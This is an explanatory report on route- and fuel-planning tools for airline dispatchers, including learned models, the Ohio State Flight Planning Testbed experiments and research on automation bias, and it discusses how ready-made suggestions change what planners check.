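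The dispatcher must also decide how long a wait to allow for. Past delays at Boston in similar weather would give a range that doesn't depend on the model. The model's own range might be too narrow for the same reason its forecast was too low.

It is much harder to establish whether the route is better, because the flight can take only one route, and even afterwards nobody knows how long it would have waited on the other. When Youlton and colleagues tried to score the suggestions from NASA's departure tool, they wrote that there was "no objective truth" to compare a score against. They used the airlines' decisions instead, counting a suggestion as good if the airline submitted it to air traffic control.

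At Dallas/Fort Worth, airlines submitted 107 of 927 suggestions, or 12 percent, between April 2022 and March 2023. NASA later reported 62 percent for Houston, though suggestions and approvals may have been counted differently there. Youlton and colleagues then trained models to predict which suggestions airlines would submit, using six facts such as the expected delay savings and whether the aircraft could receive a new route digitally. The best model was right 88 percent of the time. But airlines had turned down 347 of the 391 suggestions in the test, so a program that always predicted rejection would have been right 89 percent of the time.

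The model identified some of the submitted flights, so the six facts were of some use. Airline staff evidently had other reasons too. Weather further along the route was probably one, because the tool did not account for it and a route with a large predicted saving could lead into it. A dispatcher who cannot see what a tool left out may wrongly assume that it has already accounted for such a problem.

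### Discretionary fuel

In fuel planning, dispatchers may not follow a recommendation even when they can inspect it. Discretionary fuel is fuel that a dispatcher adds to the calculated trip, alternate and reserve amounts to cover uncertainties such as weather and congestion. US studies often call it contingency fuel. In Europe, contingency fuel is a required part of the plan, and "discretionary" usually describes extra fuel added by the captain.

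Many airlines' planning systems recommend an amount based on past flights. Kang and Hansen (2017), in *Quantile Regression Based Estimation of Statistical Contingency Fuel*, describe the method at a major US airline. The system takes the previous year's flights between the same two airports at the same scheduled hour, and compares the fuel each one burned with the fuel planned for the trip. It converts the differences to minutes and assumes that they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The amount that should be enough for 95 percent of flights is then

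recommended minutes = average difference + 1.645 × standard deviation

The airline's Boeing 737-800s burned an average of 4.0 fewer minutes of fuel than planned, with a standard deviation of 9.8 minutes. If the system treated them as one group, it would recommend 12.1 minutes of extra fuel. Covering 95 percent of those flights took 12.7 minutes, so the bell curve fits this large group well. A single route and hour may have too few flights for a reliable estimate.

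A dispatcher with the past records and a spreadsheet could reproduce this recommendation. Yet dispatchers at the airline almost always loaded more fuel than it recommended. Kang and Hansen suggest that they distrusted a figure that ignored the aircraft type and the day's weather forecast. If so, being able to inspect the method helped them see what it missed. Their concern for safety is probably also part of the explanation. Kang (2017), in *Changing Fuel Loading Behavior to Improve Airline Fuel Efficiency*, found that dispatchers gave safety an extremely high priority over the cost of extra fuel, so they could understand the recommendation perfectly and still add to it.

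Kang and Hansen then fitted three learned models to the airline's flights from 2012 and 2013, adding aircraft type, airport weather forecasts and past traffic conditions as inputs. One was a linear quantile regression, which estimates the 95 percent level directly by adding a fixed number of minutes for each condition. For example, it adds 9.5 minutes for a forecast thunderstorm at the destination and 5.3 for a low cloud ceiling. The other two combined decision trees, one using 200 trees and the other using 8,000 rounds of small corrections.

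| Method | Flights that would have used reserve fuel | With 15 minutes added |
|---|---|---|
| Airline's existing formula | 3.0% | not tested |
| Linear quantile regression | 1.6% | 0.12% |
| 8,000 rounds of small trees | 1.6% | 0.11% |
| Forest of 200 trees | 1.3% | 0.11% |
| What dispatchers actually loaded | 0.10% | not applicable |

The linear model did nearly as well as the others, and anyone can read its reasons from a list. A learned model is therefore not always opaque. The list also makes quirks much easier to spot than they would be among thousands of trees. For example, the linear model subtracts half a minute when forecasters expect snow at the departure airport, which seems to make little sense. Kang and Hansen noticed this and suggested that the model's separate adjustments for each month had already accounted for the effect of snow.

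Dispatchers' own fuel loads were safer than any of the models' recommendations. The recommendations came close only with a 15-minute buffer, which reduced the estimated saving from $24 million to $8 million. The $24 million estimate also assumed that dispatchers would follow the new recommendations exactly, which they had not done with the old ones.

*Contingency Fuel Prediction with Explainable Machine Learning for Airline Operations* (Lothaller, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests a learned model of about 600 decision trees, which the researchers acknowledge is too complex for a person to read directly. They compared it with a statistical method that a large European airline had used since 1986. Two of the researchers worked for KLM. Over four months of test flights, the learned model reduced the fuel burned to carry unneeded contingency fuel by 11 percent, with no loss of safety by the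 airline's measure. The saving was only about 3 kilograms per flight, which the researchers acknowledge is not large.

The model's training data included flights for which dispatchers had already added fuel for bad weather or traffic. The researchers did not count this fuel when they calculated how much contingency fuel each flight had needed, so some of those flights appeared to need less than they did. If dispatchers came to trust the model and stopped adding fuel, its recommendations could be too low even though it was working as trained. A dispatcher who saw only a figure of 8 minutes could not tell that it depended on colleagues' habit of adding more.

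### Conventional optimisers are hard to inspect too

Dispatchers did not inspect the conventional optimiser's reasons before learned models arrived. They entered a flight, received a route and compared it with their experience. They rarely saw the routes the program had rejected, and the software was often proprietary. For a dispatcher with 20 flights to plan, an optimiser's reasons may be as hard to inspect as a learned model's. Dispatchers' own judgement of congestion was not transparent either, though a colleague could ask about it.

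An engineer investigating an odd route from a conventional optimiser can calculate the cost of the route they expected and see why the optimiser rejected it, because the airline has written down the cost to be minimised. A learned forecast also has a stated objective, such as small errors across past flights, but that objective does not explain why it predicted a 4-minute wait in Boston today. If the forecast only supplies delays to an ordinary route search, the engineer can still inspect the search. If a model has learned from dispatchers' past choices, as parts of Flyways have, some of its goals may never have been written down.

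Most learned models, like conventional software, return the same answer when given the same inputs. But the inputs to Flyways change constantly, and its training continues while it is in use. To reproduce a suggestion from last month, an investigator would need copies of the inputs and the model as they were at the time.

Errors are easier to trace in conventional software than in a learned model. If conventional software gets a fuel figure wrong, the cause may be a bad wind forecast, an incorrect weight or an outdated performance table, and an engineer can correct it. If a learned model predicts a 4-minute wait and the aircraft waits 14 minutes, there may be no single faulty number to find. Developers can retrain the model with the new flight included, but they have to test it again to learn whether that fixed the problem or caused another.

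A conventional optimiser can apply the same arithmetic to a headwind stronger than any on record, though it can still fail if someone forgets to enter a closed area. Learned models depend more on similar cases in their training data. Akhtar, a licensed dispatcher in Qatar, warns in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers* that learned fuel predictions are less reliable for new routes, new aircraft types and unusual conditions. The paper is conceptual and offers no measurements, but Lothaller and colleagues did find that their model performed worse on long flights than on short ones.

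Kang and Hansen's results are more favourable to learned models. The airline's old formula had produced no recommendation for 31,261 flights, presumably because there were too few similar ones. The learned models covered these flights about as well as the rest. However, these flights came from the same period as the training flights, so the test does not show how well the models would work in unfamiliar weather or traffic. The old formula's blank also had some value, because dispatchers could see from it that there was too little history for a recommendation, whereas a learned model normally returns a number either way.

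Dispatchers could reasonably use a conventional optimiser without inspecting it if somebody else had done so. Saleh told Skift that the FAA had already approved the Jeppesen system, while Flyways did not need approval because it only supported decisions. Buckendorf told Kwon that no additional FAA oversight was necessary with humans in the loop. Outside inspection is therefore not required because the dispatcher reviews the route, even though the dispatcher may be unable to check the forecast that makes it look better.

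## How a ready-made suggestion changes what planners check

A dispatcher's review of a computer-generated route protects the flight only if the dispatcher still looks for problems after seeing the route. In the early 1990s, a group based at Ohio State University tested how a ready-made suggestion affects that search. They tested airline pilots first, then repeated the experiment with dispatchers. Their software did not use machine learning.

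### Three versions of one planning tool

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked each of 30 airline pilots to decide what to do about four flights that had just taken off and had storms ahead. The pilots used the Flight Planning Testbed, a Macintosh program with two colour screens. One screen showed a map with the aircraft, the waypoints and either the current weather or the forecast for an hour later. The other listed the route leg by leg, with arrival times, remaining fuel and expected turbulence. A pilot could keep up to four routes and compare their totals.

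The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

- **Sketching.** The pilot built a route by clicking on one waypoint after another. The computer then worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes.
- **Constraints.** The pilot could also set a destination and the most turbulence and precipitation to allow, and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
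- **Automatic.** The pilot had all the same tools, but the computer had already drawn an alternative route when the case began. It had searched for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation.

The automatic version therefore contained everything that was in the other two. If its users overlooked something, the cause was not missing data.

The Testbed would now be called a conventional optimiser. Its suggestions were also fairly transparent, because the researchers told each pilot in the automatic group which constraints the suggested route satisfied. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Each session lasted three hours, about half of which was training. The pilots thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could follow their reasoning as well as their choices.

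### Less exploration in Case 1, better routes in Case 2

In Case 1, a solid line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from the Portland area to Northbrook, near Chicago. The storms reached 37,000 feet and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000, so it had to fly around them. All 30 pilots routed it north. Nine of the ten pilots in each of the constraints and automatic groups chose the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storms and saved fuel. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six stayed farther north.

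The sketchers also considered more possibilities. Six of them worked out more than one route in detail, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups. Four sketchers worked out routes on both sides of the storms, and none of the other 20 pilots did.

The difference arose largely at one waypoint, DPR. Sketchers who reached it had to click on the next waypoint, which meant choosing between staying north and turning south-east towards the destination. To choose, they zoomed in and saw that the south-eastern leg ran close to the forecast storms. Several then wondered aloud what would happen if the storms moved farther north than predicted. Nearly all the other pilots looked at a finished line on a national map, saw that it cleared the storms, and accepted it. Half of the automatic group never displayed the airways and waypoints.

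Nobody made a bad decision in Case 1, because all the northern routes were reasonable. Layton and colleagues had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not foreseen this in Case 1. They acknowledged that they too had overlooked the storm's uncertainty when they designed the case.

Case 2 shows that a suggestion can help. A flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, could pass north or south of a line of storms. The southern storm looked smaller on the map, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern one had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketchers chose the southern route, which took about 8 minutes longer and burned about 3 percent more fuel. All ten pilots in the automatic group chose the northern route, as did nine of the ten in the constraints group.

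Seven of the ten sketchers opened the wind map, but only three of the ten pilots in the constraints group did. The constraints group still found the better route because the program had already included the wind in its calculation. A suggestion can therefore make up for a check that the planner skips. The planner then depends on the program having done that check correctly, since someone who has not looked at the wind will not notice if the program used the wrong wind data.

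### The poor suggestion in Case 3

The researchers designed Case 3 to make the program fail so that they could study brittleness, a tool's tendency to fail in situations that its designers or its data did not cover. Their program treated the weather forecast as certain. If the forecast showed no storm at a given place and time, the program treated that airspace as no riskier than a cloudless sky.

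The flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio in summer, with thunderstorms scattered over a wide area. Some reached 43,000 feet, again far higher than the aircraft could fly. The pilot could take a western route with some turbulence, or an eastern route that ran between two large, severe storms and extremely close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer storms over Texas can grow quickly, and the two large storms could have merged across the aircraft's path.

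The program's default settings sounded the most cautious, but they led it to the more dangerous eastern route. They allowed no turbulence or precipitation at all, which ruled out the west. The program had no rule against flying through a narrow gap between severe storms, as long as the forecast showed the gap itself as clear. If a pilot relaxed the limits to light turbulence and light precipitation, the program suggested the western route instead.

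Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, as did three in the constraints group and one sketcher.

The transcripts show how an experienced pilot could end up there. One pilot in the automatic group compared the suggested eastern route with the original one before looking at any weather. He then examined the weather and sketched a western route. When he saw moderate turbulence forecast up to 29,000 feet over the last third of that route, he rejected it and went back to the computer's suggestion. Yet the aircraft could climb to 33,000 feet, so he might have been able to fly above the turbulence. A pilot in the constraints group received the same eastern suggestion after asking for a route, but he still sketched a western one, raised its turbulent leg above the turbulence and chose it.

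The pilots who took the eastern route knew enough about storms to reject it, but did not apply that knowledge while they were planning. Smith and McCoy (1991) write in *Enroute Flight Planning*, a progress report on the experiment, that the four in the automatic group themselves judged the route a very poor choice when the researchers questioned them afterwards.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

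*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor route. The counts were four pilots and one, in groups of ten, and chance could easily produce such a gap. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30. This means that if the two designs were equivalent, a difference at least this unlikely would turn up in about three experiments out of ten. Combining the two groups that could get routes from the computer gives 7 of 20 against 1 of 10, which is no more conclusive. The researchers would have needed roughly 30 to 40 pilots per design to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between 40 and 10 percent.

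The other cases provide firmer evidence. The difference in chosen routes was significant at the 0.004 level in Case 1 and at the 0.044 level in Case 2, where the suggestion helped. The experiment therefore shows quite clearly that a suggestion changes which routes pilots examine and choose, and that it can lead them to a faster one. The evidence that it leads more pilots to choose a dangerous route comes from Case 3 and is weaker, though the transcripts add some support.

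The published counts also conflict. In a progress report written when 27 pilots had taken part, Smith and McCoy said that none of the nine pilots then in the constraints group had chosen the poor route. The final figure is three of ten, and the one pilot added since could account for only one of those three. The researchers may at first have counted only pilots who later disowned their choice, or they may have reclassified some routes. The figure for the automatic group was four of ten in both accounts.

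The sketchers' count also makes them look a little better than they were. One of them went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route required. His plan wasn't a good one, even though it isn't counted among the eight that ran between the storms.

All the pilots also worked through the cases in the same order. By Case 3, the automatic group had already received two sound suggestions, which may have made them more willing to accept a third. The fixed order is a flaw if the aim is to isolate the effect of a single suggestion, but it resembles work in an operations centre, where a poor suggestion usually arrives after many good ones.

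A suggestion does not always have much effect. In Case 4, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, an isolated storm near Dallas was drifting north-east. The northern route saved 3 minutes and 167 kilograms of fuel, while the southern one kept well clear of the storm's path. Seven pilots in the automatic group took the suggested northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups. There were fewer plausible routes than in the earlier cases, and pilots disagreed about the risk. One said, "It's 3 minutes longer to the south, but that stuff's moving to the north." Because there was no objective way to settle which pilots were right, Layton and colleagues concluded that planners need tools for building their own routes even when the computer offers one.

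### Why the researchers reject "overreliance"

Layton and colleagues considered the terms "overreliant" and "overtrusting" but called them "rather shallow labels", although an obvious explanation for Case 3 is that the pilots trusted the computer too much. Psychologists call a related failing automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's advice, or on the absence of any, instead of looking for evidence oneself.

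Their main evidence is how much the pilots in the automatic group did. The researchers counted the pilots who worked out more than one class of route in detail. One class, for example, is all the routes that pass north of a storm.

| Case | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
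| 4 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In Case 3, the automatic group compared more classes of route than any other group. This is probably partly because of how the comparisons were counted, since the computer had already supplied one route and a pilot had to add only one from another class. Even so, nine of the ten pilots did add one, which suggests that they were not blindly accepting the computer's answer.

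Layton and colleagues describe two habits that together led some pilots to accept the computer's plan too easily. These pilots rejected the western route because of a single drawback, its turbulence, without comparing it with the risks in the east. They then needed another plan and took the computer's, which was already on the screen, without holding it to the standard they had used to reject the western route.

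A sketcher who chose the eastern route made a similar mistake without any suggestion. Each time, he picked the next waypoint that looked farthest from a storm. Each choice was sensible when he made it, but together they put his route between the two severe storms. He never compared the whole eastern route with the western one, and he too said afterwards that the west was clearly better.

If the problem is that a finished line on a map hides the choice at each waypoint, the airline needs to change the display. An airline that blames overreliance will probably tell its dispatchers to be more sceptical instead, but the pilot who rejected the western route was already being sceptical about the wrong route.

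However, the researchers may go too far in setting aside the label "overreliance". A planner who accepts a suggested plan by default is still relying on it in a sense, even after looking at others. The automatic group also said less than the sketchers about the forecast's uncertainty, or nothing at all, as if the computer had dealt with it. The label describes that outcome reasonably well, though it doesn't explain how it came about.

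Other research also suggests that trust is only part of the problem. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, participants adjusted their trust appropriately to the reliability of a route-planning aid and still performed worse. The study suggests that they may have anchored on the aid's incorrect result, meaning their own answers stayed too close to the first one they saw. The aid was for analysts, not airline dispatchers, but if the result holds more widely, a dispatcher could know that a tool is unreliable and still plan a worse route after seeing its suggestion.

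Smith and McCoy apply the same reasoning to the usual safeguard of keeping a person "in the loop". The argument for it is that designers may fail to foresee a situation, misjudge how the program will respond, knowingly leave something out for lack of time or technology, or make a programming error. Smith and McCoy accept this, but point out that dispatchers and pilots make mistakes too and can consider only so many routes in the time they have. They conclude that the principle identifies a decision designers have to make but does not settle it. A designer still has to work out which situations can arise, how the program will behave in each, and how a person using the program's particular screen will respond.

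### What changes when the forecast is learned

Because the Testbed followed written rules, the effect in these experiments does not depend on machine learning or on an especially opaque tool. An airline that replaced a learned model with a conventional optimiser would still have to decide when to show dispatchers the optimiser's route.

Machine learning could reduce the weakness in Case 3. A learned model can estimate how likely a storm is to grow, whereas the Testbed could only treat the forecast as true. That helps if the estimate is good and the route search or the dispatcher uses it.

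When a route depends on a learned forecast, the map may also lack the evidence that the sketchers relied on. They noticed the danger in Case 1 because the map showed the storm next to the leg they were considering. The route to Boston that saves seven minutes depends on a predicted queue of aircraft, which an ordinary weather map does not show. A dispatcher could sketch that route one waypoint at a time and find no reason to doubt the predicted wait. Sketching would still draw attention to storms, winds and closed airspace, but it might do little to expose an error in a congestion forecast.

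### Evidence from dispatchers

The Ohio State group repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, though it had planned to recruit 30, ten for each version. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes it as otherwise identical to the pilot study. The researchers wanted to know when a computer's suggestion changes how dispatchers plan, for better or worse, and how well dispatchers recognise that a flight needs a new route.

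Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, then analysed the 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots together. They found that a suggestion appearing early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can significantly affect how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives. A dispatcher who sees a suggested route first may therefore assess the weather differently, as well as give the route too much credit.

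The joint analysis reports the effect for dispatchers as well as pilots, but the 40 percent in Case 3 is for pilots only. Dispatchers might do better, because they choose routes every day and many know their region's weather patterns well. They might also do worse at work than in the Testbed, where participants handled one flight at a time without phone interruptions. Even the combined sample of 57 people has only about 19 for each version, too few to measure a rate precisely.

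AWIN, a later prototype from Honeywell Laboratories, brought automatic routes closer to a dispatcher's ordinary work. It searched for the route that used the least fuel while avoiding storms, icing, turbulence and other hazards. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weather Avoidance using Route Optimization* (Dorneich, Olofinboba and colleagues, 2002) describes a plan to test it on 32 student or recently certified dispatchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. The paper gives the method and the results the researchers expected, but no measurements of how dispatchers performed.

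Each dispatcher was to plan 12 flights using recorded weather from real days. For six of them, the screen would show hazards on the route map and a route generated by the program to avoid them. For the other six, the dispatcher would get the airline's prepared routes, could change them by hand, and would have to look up the weather separately. The researchers planned to measure fuel used, distance flown through hazardous weather, planning time, the number of weather sources consulted, workload, trust and situational awareness.

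The comparison would show whether the new system as a whole was better than the old way of working, but it could not isolate the effect of the suggestion because the generated route and the weather overlay always appeared together. If dispatchers using the new system avoided more storms, the overlay alone might be the reason. The Testbed avoided this problem by giving every group the same weather map.

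The statistical plan also appears to count the data twice. It allows for 768 planned flights, but 32 dispatchers with 12 flights each would produce only 384. An analysis based on the larger number would make the results look more certain than they were.

AWIN had a weakness similar to the Testbed's. A meteorologist would draw each hazard as a polygon and give it a severity from 1 to 4, and routes were to avoid levels 3 and 4. The polygons give dispatchers a common standard, which is useful because dispatchers at the same airline often disagree about which weather to avoid. But a polygon has a sharp edge, so a route just outside it looks clear even though the storm may grow before the aircraft arrives. To find out whether dispatchers notice this risk, an experiment would need cases like Case 3, in which the generated route is deliberately poor.

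### How rare poor suggestions add up

Poor suggestions can matter even if they are rare, because a large airline plans so many flights. Suppose an airline operates 1,500 flights a day, its tool suggests one route for each, and 1 suggestion in 200 is poor. These rates are invented, but they show how the numbers combine:

poor suggestions per day = 1,500 ÷ 200 = 7.5

poor routes released per day = 7.5 × share of poor suggestions that dispatchers accept

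If dispatchers accept 40 percent of the poor suggestions, as the automatic group did in Case 3, they release 3 poor routes a day. The sketchers received no suggestion, so their 10 percent represents how often planners would choose the poor route unaided. At that rate, dispatchers would release 0.75 poor routes a day. The suggestions would therefore add 2.25 poor releases a day, or about 820 a year. Most would probably cause no harm, because the captain can refuse the route or steer around a storm that has grown.

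The benefits add up as well. Suppose one flight in ten presents a choice like the one in Case 2, and 40 percent of dispatchers working alone would pick the slower route. On 150 such flights a day, good suggestions would save 60 of them 8 minutes each, or eight hours of flying in total. The airline would see the savings in its fuel bills, but it might never notice the additional poor releases unless two storms merged at the wrong time.

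A more accurate tool may not reduce the number of poor releases. If the developers halve the error rate to 1 in 400, the number of poor suggestions falls from 7.5 to 3.75 a day. But if dispatchers then check less because the tool has improved, and accept 80 percent of the poor suggestions instead of 40 percent, they still release 3 a day.

An airline's overall acceptance rate does not show any of this. The 32 percent in the Flyways trial could mean that dispatchers rejected nearly all the poor suggestions or that they accepted good and poor ones alike. To tell which, the airline would have to know which suggestions were poor. It could have experts review a sample, or plant poor suggestions in a training simulator, as the Testbed researchers did.

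### Changing when and how the computer advises

Layton and colleagues propose that the computer keep searching for routes but show the best one in each class, such as one north of a storm and one south of it. Without the search, pilots in Case 2 wasted fuel, and one sketcher in Case 3 needed six attempts to draw the route he finally chose. A planner who has to choose between two routes has a reason to look at the weather around both, whereas a planner shown a single route may simply accept or reject it.

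They did not test this, and they warn that planners might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. Another difficulty is that, with its default settings, the program would not have offered the western route in Case 3, because every version of it broke the rule against turbulence. The program would have to relax its limits separately for each class and show each route's turbulence, fuel use and distance from storms.

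They also suggest that the program could warn the planner when a suggested route passes too close to a developing storm, or withhold that route. Either would have helped in Case 3. But the designers would have had to anticipate the danger to write the rule, and brittleness comes from dangers they did not anticipate.

The computer could instead wait until the planner has a route and then criticise it. In Case 2, such a critic would show a sketcher that the southern route has a headwind and takes 8 minutes longer. The planner would already have looked at the map and formed a view of the storms. Smith's *Personal favorites from our work at OSU* lists a 1999 experiment on this kind of interactive critiquing, but it used a medical laboratory task, not flight planning. A critic would also share the weaknesses of the program behind it. In Case 3, a critic using the Testbed's rules would have flagged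 the turbulence on the sound western route but not the gap between the storms.

Alaska Airlines came close to this order in its first year with Flyways, because alerts appeared only after the dispatcher had chosen a plan. Each alert offered a complete alternative instead of a criticism, so the dispatcher still had to work out what, if anything, was wrong with the original plan. But the timing at least ensured that somebody had studied the weather before the computer's route appeared. A tool that fills in the route at the start would lose that advantage, even if it suggested the same routes.

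In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller goes further and proposes "evaluative AI", which gives no recommendation. The user decides which options to consider, and the program presents the evidence for and against each one. Before choosing a route in Case 3, the pilot would see both the evidence for the eastern route (the forecast shows no turbulence or rain along it) and the evidence against it (two severe storms are close by on either side).

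This would have helped in Case 3 only if the program had treated the nearby storms as evidence. The Testbed did not account for uncertainty, so it could have offered little evidence against the eastern route. A learned forecast causes a related problem, because the main evidence for the Boston flight's suggested route is the predicted wait, which is the model's own output. The program would have to add independent evidence, such as past waits.

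In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang, Feger and colleagues compared two forms of support for 32 professional pilots deciding where to divert a flight that could not continue as planned. One recommended airports. The other, continuous support, helped pilots gather and assess information throughout the decision, so that they could reason forwards from the situation instead of backwards from an answer. With continuous support, pilots could think more about matters the system did not cover. They decided faster when they had both forms, but their forward reasoning could be disrupted.

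That result suggests that an airline may be able to give planners a recommendation and still have them think independently. However, it comes from pilots choosing an airport from a list short enough for them to consider every entry. Dispatchers plan many more flights, and the number of possible routes between Seattle and Boston alone is practically unlimited. Dispatchers would still need a program to narrow down the routes.

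The dispatcher's workload limits all of these remedies. The Testbed pilots had about an hour and a half for four cases, or a little over 20 minutes per flight. At that pace, sketching every route before seeing the computer's would take most of the half-hour that a dispatcher with 20 flights has for each. An airline could hold back the suggestion only on flights with storms or heavy traffic ahead, and show it immediately on the rest. But it would have to pick those flights in advance, partly from the same forecasts that the dispatcher is supposed to question.

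## What aviation safety research says about automation people cannot see into

When software proposes the route, the dispatcher's job shifts from making a plan to checking one. Pilots and plant operators went through a similar change decades ago, and most of the research on its effects studied them or student volunteers. Not all of it applies to dispatchers, because they have more time than pilots and can consult a colleague at the next desk, but they also handle many flights at once and may never learn that a plan was poor.

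### Supervising a computer that plans better

Engineers often automate a job because people are slow and make mistakes. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers then leave people to do whatever was too hard to automate and to notice when the automation fails. The paper is mainly about process industries, and its argument draws on other researchers' experiments.

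After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. A computer can also weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the supervisor's judgement should settle a disagreement.

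Staying attentive is less of a problem in a dispatch office, where decisions arrive all day, but dispatchers still have trouble judging a congestion forecast because they have little to compare it with. Having half an hour instead of ten seconds to judge it helps only if they have other evidence to look at.

Bainbridge recommended that a computer whose decisions a person must monitor in detail use methods and criteria the person can follow, even if they are less efficient. The loss in efficiency may be small, as it was for the readable linear model in Kang and Hansen's fuel study.

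Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the situation is beyond control, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. A route planner can fail unnoticed in a different way, because the route search still returns a tidy route with complete fuel figures even when a congestion forecast is far too low.

### Planning skills that fade

People remember best what they use often, and they learn to handle a complex process by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge therefore worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

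Some evidence for this comes from Stephen Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and his colleagues, who tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots had an average of 17,844 flight hours, 73 percent of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports that their hand-eye skills had held up well but their thinking skills had suffered. The sample was small, and testing pilots once cannot show directly how much skill each had lost.

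In *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) studied flight planning because it depends almost entirely on thinking skills. Volz argued that pilots' mental skills may fade, much as their physical ones do, when software does the work for them.

A dispatcher who reviews 20 suggested routes a day still practises reading weather, but gets less practice at thinking up alternatives. At Alaska, anyone hired since 2021 has probably worked with suggestions from the start. A dispatcher who is out of practice can usually take a few extra minutes or ask someone for help, which a pilot in trouble often cannot. But there may be no spare time or help if the tool stops working on a stormy afternoon and everyone in the room has to plan by hand at the same time. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant themselves for a short period in each shift. Dispatchers could similarly plan a flight or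 two each shift without suggestions.

### Surprises and missing feedback

An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something the user was counting on. Sarter, Woods and Billings made the term well known in *Automation Surprises* (1997), a review that drew heavily on airline cockpit research. Typically, the pilot gives an instruction, the automation later changes its target or mode by itself, and the display barely shows the change. On some airliners, for example, one knob sets either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. A pilot who has lost track of the mode can command a dangerous descent by entering a number that would be safe in the other mode.

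A user surprised by automation has the wrong idea of what the computer is doing. This differs from automation bias, in which the user relies on the computer instead of looking for evidence. More scepticism about the computer's advice would not necessarily help a surprised user, who needs a clearer display or a better understanding of the system.

A planning tool can cause surprises too. Flyways may propose several changes in the two hours before departure, and a dispatcher might not know why a route that looked best at nine had disappeared by ten. The dispatcher may also get no signal comparable to the odd aircraft behavior that usually alerts a pilot to a surprise.

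Smith, Billings and colleagues (1999), in *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System*, quote a dispatcher on the freer routing rules of the 1990s: "there's no feedback. Nobody's getting smarter." The researchers compared predicted with actual fuel use on 267 regular flights at one major airline over five months. The airline had flown each of these flights at least 20 times, with the same cities, departure time and aircraft type. Of the 267, 94 routinely burned more fuel than the planning software predicted. For about a fifth of those 94, the excess was greater than the fuel the freer route was supposed to save. One flight from Dallas to Orange County should have saved 759 pounds of fuel compared with the FAA's preferred route, but on average it burned 254 pounds more.

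Chance would account for at most about 13 of the 94, given the significance level the researchers used. They acknowledged that the fuel predictions might have been biased. To find out more, students watched flights from Los Angeles to Dallas in the summer of 1996. Two of the departures arrived in the midday rush. Controllers moved 33 percent of the flights on one and 39 percent on the other from the northern route the airline had filed to the southern route it had tried to avoid.

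The software was conventional, and dispatchers could not see the pattern in any single plan. A learned model trained on such records could have found it, which is an argument for using one. The dispatchers could also have learned it if somebody had shown them the records. Smith and colleagues describe a tool that showed dispatchers these records by drawing filed and flown routes on the same map. For one early flight from Chicago to Atlanta, it showed that 43 percent of the flights in April 1998 had to circle before landing, and that the average flight burned 20 percent more fuel than the uncorrected estimate.

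### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the computer raised no alarm. In an error of commission, a person follows the computer's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They also had to press a button when the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

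| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Any response to the six unannounced events counted as correct. The 6.0 follows from the totals. Students without the aid had no wrong instruction to follow, so they apparently got full marks on those events.

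The aid therefore caused errors and still improved the overall score. It added about 0.13 correct responses for every event it handled properly and cost about 0.52 for every event it got wrong or missed. If students behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the gains and losses would balance when

0.13 × share handled properly = 0.52 × share missed or wrong

which happens at 80 percent. Below that, the students would do better without the aid. This calculation treats all events as equally important. An airline would want a far more reliable tool if its rare errors involved fuel or storms and its successes saved a few minutes.

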